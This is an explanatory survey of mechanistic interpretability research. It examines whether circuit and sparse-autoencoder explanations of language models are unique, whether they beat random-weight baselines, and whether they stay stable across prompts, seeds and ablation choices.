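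A second experiment makes the low score less reassuring. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that would change facts, for example by making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction with no path to the output, or when they patched the whole MLP. A researcher who checked only whether the answer had changed would have missed this.

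### Simpler maps, more interventions or weaker claims

One remedy is to allow only simple explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for probes and SAEs. Allowing only linear maps would exclude Sutter and colleagues' lookup tables but not the diagonal patch, because a single direction is about as simple as an explanation can be. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough either, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. SAEs trained to favour sparsity in the same way can also learn different features when only the random seed changes.

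Testing on new data is another partial safeguard. Trying new names exposed the flexible maps. But Makelov and colleagues had already tested their GPT-2 direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still had its effect, because the dormant path is available whatever the names are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a wider range of interventions for networks with redundant paths, but some of these put the network into states it never reaches by itself. In the XOR circuit with 24 readings, forcing "neither input is 1" to be true and "not both inputs are 1" to be false could separate two readings that share the same cut-offs. The result would show how the next layer handles a contradiction that never arises in normal operation. The diagonal patch had the same fault because it set the dormant unit, which is otherwise always 0, to 2.

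An intervention can sometimes distinguish two programs without putting either into a state it never reaches normally. On the input A = 0 and B = 1, forcing the second intermediate value to 1 gives P the same intermediate values it has when both inputs are 1, and leaves Q unchanged. Both programs are then in states they reach normally, and their outputs still differ. Swapping activations from real prompts into a language model is a similar approach, but it doesn't guarantee a state the model would normally reach, because the swapped activations come from one run and the rest from another, and the combination may never occur.

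The remaining option is to claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which equivalence class their evidence identifies, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In all 24 readings of the XOR circuit, one neuron in the first layer signals "not both" and the other signals "neither". A researcher could report that the two neurons together distinguish inputs with zero, one and two ones, without deciding which neuron has which role.

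An equivalence class depends on which interventions researchers have tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and the difference appears only near a magnet. A new intervention can likewise split a class that had seemed indivisible.

Sometimes the explanations that fit equally well differ only in ways that don't matter. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together, the method can't separate them, however much data it has.

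A larger class may also be harmless, depending on what the explanations are for. For example, a safety team that wants to know whether a model will refuse a new kind of jailbreak needs to choose between the surviving explanations of its refusals only if they give different predictions. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that some explanations will always remain tied, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. P and Q are not tied in this way, because one intervention separates them. Researchers should at least look for such an intervention before accepting that explanations of a language model are tied.

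### What would settle it for a real model

Researchers can show that a behaviour has more than one explanation by finding two incompatible ones that both pass every agreed test. Showing that it has only one is much harder, because nobody can list all the alternatives in a model with billions of weights. A proof could show this, but only under assumptions about how the model stores information, which researchers would also have to check. Without a proof, the best evidence would be that researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to find another explanation.

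Before starting such a search, researchers would need to agree on which prompts count as the behaviour, which interventions are allowed, and how closely the predictions must match the results. One team could publish an explanation that meets this standard, and another could try to build a different one that also meets it, preferably using another method. If the second team succeeded, both teams would look for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, record their predictions, and run it. To allow for the hydra effect, they would measure how later layers respond as well as how the output changes.

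The work on GPT-2 Small shows what one round of this might look like. On one account, attention steps in layers 7 and 8 pass on the order of the names, and later attention steps use that order to pick the correct name. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found suggested a rival account, in which the MLP in layer 8 carries the order. If the rival account were right, patching the whole MLP should have weakened the model's preference for the correct name. Instead, patching strengthened it slightly. This counts strongly against the rival account but does not show that the attention account is the only one left.

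## Whether current scores separate learned structure from random structure

Agreeing on a score does little to help two teams settle which of their rival explanations is right if a network that has learned nothing would score just as high. Researchers can check this by running the explanation method on such a network, for example BERT with random weights. If the score barely falls, the trained model's score is almost no evidence that the method found something the model had learned.

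### Saliency maps and control tasks

Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of a picture a classifier's answer supposedly depended on. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Others, such as guided backpropagation, still outlined the object, which suggests that they were largely detecting edges in the picture.

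Hewitt and Liang randomised the task instead of the model in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 3 and "run" always 11, and trained a probe to predict the labels from activations. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one reaches 90% on the control task and the other 60%, their selectivities are 5 and 35 points, so the second gives better evidence about the activations. The randomised BERT test applied Adebayo's approach of randomising the model to probes.

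### How a feature description gets its score

An SAE can have tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. They show the model the texts on which a direction is most active, and it writes a short description such as "legal clauses". A second model, or another copy of the same one, then gets the description without the activations and predicts where the direction is active. The better it predicts, the higher the description's score.

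In the first version of this method, from OpenAI in 2023, the second model predicted a strength from 0 to 10 for every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that the scale loses detail and that most scores were low. Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. The paper also notes that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns instead of a good description.

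Predicting every strength takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use one of two yes-or-no tests. In detection, the second model predicts which passages activate the direction. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in each passage, either the ones that activate the direction or others, and the model identifies which passages have the right tokens marked. Researchers commonly score either test by the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

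### Features in transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- one in which every weight was random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights it replaced;
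- one that kept the trained token vectors and output matrix, but had random weights everywhere else;
- the original model before its first training step;
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise instead of token vectors, so that "dog" looked different each time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen directions from each SAE and took the fuzzing test on them. On the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped. The control did little better than guessing, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything. To score well, a direction has to respond to the text in some consistent way, and directions in a random network can do that too.

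The result was weaker in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-weight model scored relatively poorly, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues also note that Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. The test therefore seems less informative for the larger models that most people want to explain.

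Examples from the random networks show why the scores were high. One direction in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers or the papers a driver has to carry. Its description mentions the word "papers", so it is broadly correct. As in the randomised BERT, each word still has a consistent vector that an SAE can find. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be describing this simple computation faithfully.

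They also offer a mathematical reason why random networks might preserve more than single words. Suppose that a few concepts are active at a time in the input, with strengths $z$, and that a matrix $D$ combines them into the vector $x = Dz$. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The same few strengths $z$ remain, but their directions are now $WD$. An SAE could therefore find sparse structure that comes from the text rather than from training. Real layers are more complicated, and in toy experiments random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether the sparsity comes more from the text or from the random layers.

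According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The example of "papers" fits this explanation, because a direction that is active on one word is the easiest kind to describe. If a random network has mostly such directions, its average score can match that of a trained network whose directions are more interesting but harder to describe.

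To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction spreads its activation over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a direction's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A direction that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy isn't a good sign by itself. But only the trained model had directions that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average description score didn't show this difference.

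Reconstruction scores had the same weakness, as they were often similar for trained and random models. Researchers also measure how much worse a model's predictions get when an SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. This measure is useless for a random model because its predictions are bad either way. To test it, or any other score that depends on the model's output, researchers have to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE.

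### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this, but first they tested SAEs on artificial activations for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. In one version of the test, every feature was active 0.625% of the time. In the other, activation rates ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, to imitate the many rare features that researchers find in real models.

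The experiment covered four types of SAE, which differ in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one activation can use more directions than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction, and Matryoshka arranges its directions in a hierarchy. Every SAE had 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the ground truth.

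The researchers then compared two measurements. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}.$$

The second was the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

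When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK direction with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data were sufficient to recover them, but the other three types of SAE learned different directions that still reconstructed the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on the number of active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

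When the rates varied, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The training objective makes this expected, because a feature that is active once in 100,000 activations hardly affects the average error, so an SAE gains little by giving it a direction.

The test was hard in one respect, because it packed 20 active features into 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues later trained on Gemma-2-2B mostly used 160 active directions in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. The test was easy in another respect, because its features were active independently of one another, whereas real ones are correlated. Of the same four SAE types, all but TopK also did badly on SynthSAEBench, a newer artificial test with correlated features. With 20 active directions,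 TopK explained 90% of the variance and its average best similarity was 0.64, while Matryoshka explained 77% with a similarity of 0.31. Explained variance ranked the four types correctly on that test, but it made all of them look better than they were.

Explained variance is also easy to obtain without an SAE. In an informal forum comparison, *stefanhex s shortform* sorted real activations into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, compared with 90% or more for many SAEs.

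### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for their second test Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions they had partly prevented from learning. An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder determines when each direction is active and how strongly, and the decoder contains the directions themselves. The researchers made three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
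- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move a little, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each direction stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

They trained these alongside full SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 directions for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They used the same 500 million tokens for all of them.

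GPT-4o-mini described 200 directions from each SAE. To score each description, it then judged which of 100 passages activated the direction. Half of the passages did. With BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the full SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some soft-frozen directions had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness".

The probing test picked the single direction that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measured how well a probe on that direction alone could classify new texts. The causal editing test tried to change one fact and leave others alone. Researchers encoded the word "Paris" with the SAE, replaced some of its strengths with those for "Tokyo", and decoded the result. The edit succeeded if the model now placed Paris in Japan but still said that Parisians speak French. The score is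 the average of two parts: how often the intended fact changed, and how often the others stayed the same. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, the averages over three random seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

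The baselines come surprisingly close to full SAEs, which is a fairer summary than Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the two match. They report 0.69 for the baselines against 0.72 for full SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, but these figures take the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did poorly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. In their statistical tests across all three layers, the full SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance.

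### How random the baselines were

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it can learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point $r$ can still have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. If $u$ is a real feature, $d$ has a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, but that doesn't rule out 0.6. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores seem to need little movement in the directions, though they may need some.

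Description and probing scores depend on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for them. It did clearly worse than the full SAE. Only about 30% of its directions had a description score above 0.7, and its probing score was 0.64. That probing score is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably for two reasons. The frozen encoder works on the activations of a trained model, so even random combinations of them carry information about the text. And with 73,728 directions to choose from, the best one for any concept is likely to score well partly by chance.

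Causal editing scores near 0.5 also need care, because an edit that changes nothing gets 0 for the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, which averages to 0.5. One frozen decoder for Llama failed in training, explaining none of the variance, and its probe did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the corresponding full SAE. Every score on layer 19 of Gemma was also close to 0.5. The near-ties on those two layers therefore reflect how little the edits achieved more than whether SAEs learn. On layer 12, where editing worked, the full SAE scored 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

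One might object that an SAE captures a concept with several directions rather than one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five directions. On layer 12, the full SAE then scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80, which widened the gap from about 0.03 to 0.05. They interpret the small gap as evidence against the objection, but the widening slightly supports it.

These experiments show that a good score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found features the model learned. They don't show that SAEs find no such features, and Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising the evaluation, not SAEs as such. If an SAE with largely random directions gets 0.88 on a test, a score of 0.90 should barely change anyone's opinion of an SAE, for better or worse. Because partly random TopK SAEs also scored well on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues infer that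 TopK's success on the artificial features doesn't carry over to real models. That inference calls for the same caution, since by their own argument these scores can't show whether an SAE has recovered the features.

### Circuits against random circuits

Faithfulness scores for circuits also need a comparison. A score of 0.2, where 0 is a perfect match with the full model, is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reaches a chosen size, then tests whether a published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them.

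They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models:

- **Names (IOI):** GPT-2 Small chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi.
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
- **Induction:** a two-layer model completes a word it has seen before, such as "Dursley" after "Durs".
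- **Docstring:** a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

All four passed, and the two in GPT-2 Small passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. A large random circuit can fail this badly because it may omit an essential connection. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit has a 90% chance of including each, it includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

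Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests. Equivalence asks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. Independence asks whether, after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's. Minimality asks whether every connection in the circuit matters, and this test has a random baseline of its own. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, on the assumption that it does nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its connections. A real connection has to make more difference than most of these. For comparison, they included two circuits in models that they had built from known programs:

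| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The pass for the Docstring circuit is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of its connections made a significant difference. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% in the names circuit, without making either less faithful. The induction circuit's pass on independence is also weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes this test when the researchers fail to detect a relationship, which is more likely with little data, and the induction task had only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that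 they didn't measure how often the test misses a real relationship.

In a further test, removing each of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But for the two tasks in GPT-2 Small, removing the published circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with ones from a similar prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. Damage alone is therefore an unreliable measure of a circuit's quality.

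Circuits do better than SAEs in these comparisons, but their baseline is easier to beat. Researchers searched for the published circuits, sometimes for months, and then compared them with circuits chosen at random. The SAE baseline was stronger because the frozen SAEs were trained on as much data as the full ones. In a more demanding test of circuits, researchers would run the same search on a model with random weights and measure how faithful the resulting circuit is. The flexible maps that aligned untrained networks with an algorithm show that a thorough enough search can succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

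### What a discriminating score would have to do

A score that separates learned from random structure must fall when researchers remove the learning, and the baseline should get the same effort as the real method. For new kinds of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three partly random versions on the same data, evaluating them on the same tests, and repeating the comparison with several seeds. They advise comparing the gap on each test separately, since a single overall result could hide a baseline that does well on one test and badly on another. The score also needs a known lower limit. For example, causal editing results would be easier to interpret if researchers reported how far each SAE scored above an edit that does nothing.

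Tests of descriptions need harder wrong answers than random text, which made the test of Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions easy. In a random network, Heap and colleagues found a direction that was active on "small" and whose description included "Adjectives describing size". That description would fail a test that used passages about large dogs or tiny houses. If a direction is supposed to respond to meaning, a good test would also include the same word in a different sense, so that a direction that responds to the word alone would score badly. Researchers could then count the directions that respond to many different words and still pass, and compare that count with the one for a random network.

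Even a perfect description of when a direction is active doesn't show that the model uses it. Feldhus and Kopf report growing demand for causal evaluation, and several groups now steer the model along a direction and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. The repair test for neurons by Tigges and colleagues is similar. These tests need a baseline, because steering along a random direction can also change the output.

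Finally, a score should rise as explanations become more accurate, which researchers can check only when they know the right answer. Explained variance failed this check on the 3,200 artificial features, because SAEs that recovered 8% of them scored the same as SAEs that recovered 43%. Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2024 with transformers trained on board games, where they could judge SAEs against the positions on the board. By that measure, SAEs did considerably better on trained models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language, because concepts in text tend to be rare, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be. A random network can therefore preserve much of the structure of a text, but not necessarily that of a game.

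## Whether explanations survive a change of prompt, seed or method

Even a score that separates trained models from random ones may depend on the prompts, random seed or settings a researcher happened to use. An explanation is robust to a change if repeating the analysis with that change gives the same explanation. Researchers can vary the inputs, the seed that fixes a method's random starting point, the amount of training data for a tool such as an SAE, or their own choices, such as how to ablate a component.

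What a failure means depends on what was changed. A model may process new prompts differently, so a different explanation could be right for them. But a new seed for an SAE, or a new kind of ablation, leaves the model unchanged.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what individual neurons in BERT's last layer stand for. They ran the trained model on a large set of sentences and read the ten that activated a neuron most strongly. On questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash meant. It responded most to statements that began with a date on sentences from Wikipedia, and to characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie on sentences from novels.

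One description could cover all three, as one did for Cammarata's "pr" neuron. A neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets picked the same way for a random direction in the activations, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything.

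Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. If the Quora sentences furthest out along neuron 221 happen to be questions about songs, they will fill the top ten even if the neuron has nothing to do with songs.

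Some associations between neurons and words did hold across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. In a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. A reader could not identify these pairs from the top ten sentences in one dataset.

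### Circuits extracted from different prompts

Circuits also vary with the prompts, but different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in which the model has to continue a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. Their search method, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output.

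The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but further tests suggested that the models copy rare and common tokens in a similar way. Someone who compared only the diagrams could miss this. When Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on tokens from other bands, connections found in only one band's circuits helped there too. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap activations between runs on rare and common tokens without disrupting the computation.

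Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. If two connections in a model can substitute for each other, the search will drop one of them, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which.

The tests could have missed a small specialisation. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supported the same conclusion, but both tasks are simple. By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that rephrasing the same input can often produce a substantially different circuit, and that looking for sparser circuits doesn't solve this. Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who showed in 2024 that the published circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 Small can fail systematically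 on harmless inputs. Finding a new circuit doesn't show that the old explanation was too narrow unless the old circuit also stops working.

### How the choice of ablation changes a faithfulness score

Researchers can disagree even when the model and the prompts are the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a precedent from neuroscience, in which research groups got different results from the same brain scans and the same question. In circuit research, one influential choice is how to ablate everything outside the circuit. A common measure of a circuit's faithfulness is

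$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's score on the task, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0%, and one that matches the full model gets 100%.

Suppose the task is to choose the right name, and the score is the probability that the model gives to that name. These numbers are invented:

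| Ablation | Everything ablated | Circuit only | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Set to the average over similar prompts | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 90% |

The circuit is the same in both rows. A name comes next in all the similar prompts, so their average activations preserve this fact. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well as pick the right name.

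Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found differences like this for the names circuit in GPT-2 Small. They measured the gap between the circuit's scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. They didn't subtract the gap for a fully ablated model, but this probably matters little here, because such a model should score both names about equally.

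The circuit's discoverers had replaced whole components with their average activations at particular positions in the sentence and reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and some combinations of choices gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher. Computing the average activations from more prompts raised the score again. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had used exactly the same method.

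A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. In an invented example, the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/5, or 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit for names also scored substantially higher when the researchers divided first. Its scores varied so much between prompts that a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

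Knowing the program a model runs doesn't always settle which of these ablations is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activations to zero removes the positions and breaks the program. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task, and the program doesn't specify whether it does.

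Researchers often define a circuit as a set of connections but test it by keeping every outgoing connection from the components involved. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it put back many connections that the search had removed.

Other kinds of explanation have similar problems. Kamp notes in *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (2026) that methods that score the relevance of each word in a prompt tend to disagree about the same prediction. Kamp also finds that common faithfulness measures can measure unintended effects, particularly when the model performs badly.

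### Why searches for circuits give different answers

An exact test of every connection needs a separate run of the model for each one, so researchers usually estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes, scores all the connections at once and keeps the $k$ most important. If a connection carries the activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on an altered one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

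$$\hat S = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a m .$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ measures how quickly the task score $m$ changes with the activation. The estimate is exact only if this rate stays constant from $a$ to $a'$.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compared these estimates with exact effects in GPT-2 Small. The exact effect of a connection already varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

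Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but when only the top $k$ connections are kept, a small error in the averages can change which ones make up the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.05 and 1.00, and their effects vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker connection will appear stronger more than a third of the time, and a circuit with room for only one of them will then include the wrong one.

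To measure how much whole circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The researchers also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's. These are averages over GPT-2 Small, two versions of Llama 3.2 1B and the tasks they tested:

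| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New set of prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhat more robust to new wording than to sampling noise. The order is surprising because new prompts from the same source should change a circuit about as much as resampling does, if the sets are the same size. The researchers also didn't paraphrase prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the rows don't all cover the same tasks.

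Changing the analyst's settings had larger effects. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections. Changing how the method ablates and how it combines scores across prompts produced a circuit of 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the names task, the same model's circuits also differed greatly, but each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. We can learn little from those differences about how many good explanations exist, because none of the circuits was a good explanation.

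Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. An overlap of 0.8 means that two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. But the measure gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit could fall short even if its most important part never changed. Makou and colleagues found an unchanging core of this kind in Pythia.

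### SAE features across seeds and training data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

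By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for the remaining features only slowly. Among nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some features without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can miss a feature that people would find meaningful, so failing to find a deception feature in one SAE is poor evidence that the model has none. However, features of random networks can also have good descriptions, so the model doesn't necessarily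 use the citation feature.

Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Standard SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, although TopK SAEs had recovered almost all the artificial features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a training objective can lead every SAE to the same mistake. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma 2 collection, which may partly explain why another group found matching features in neighbouring layers.

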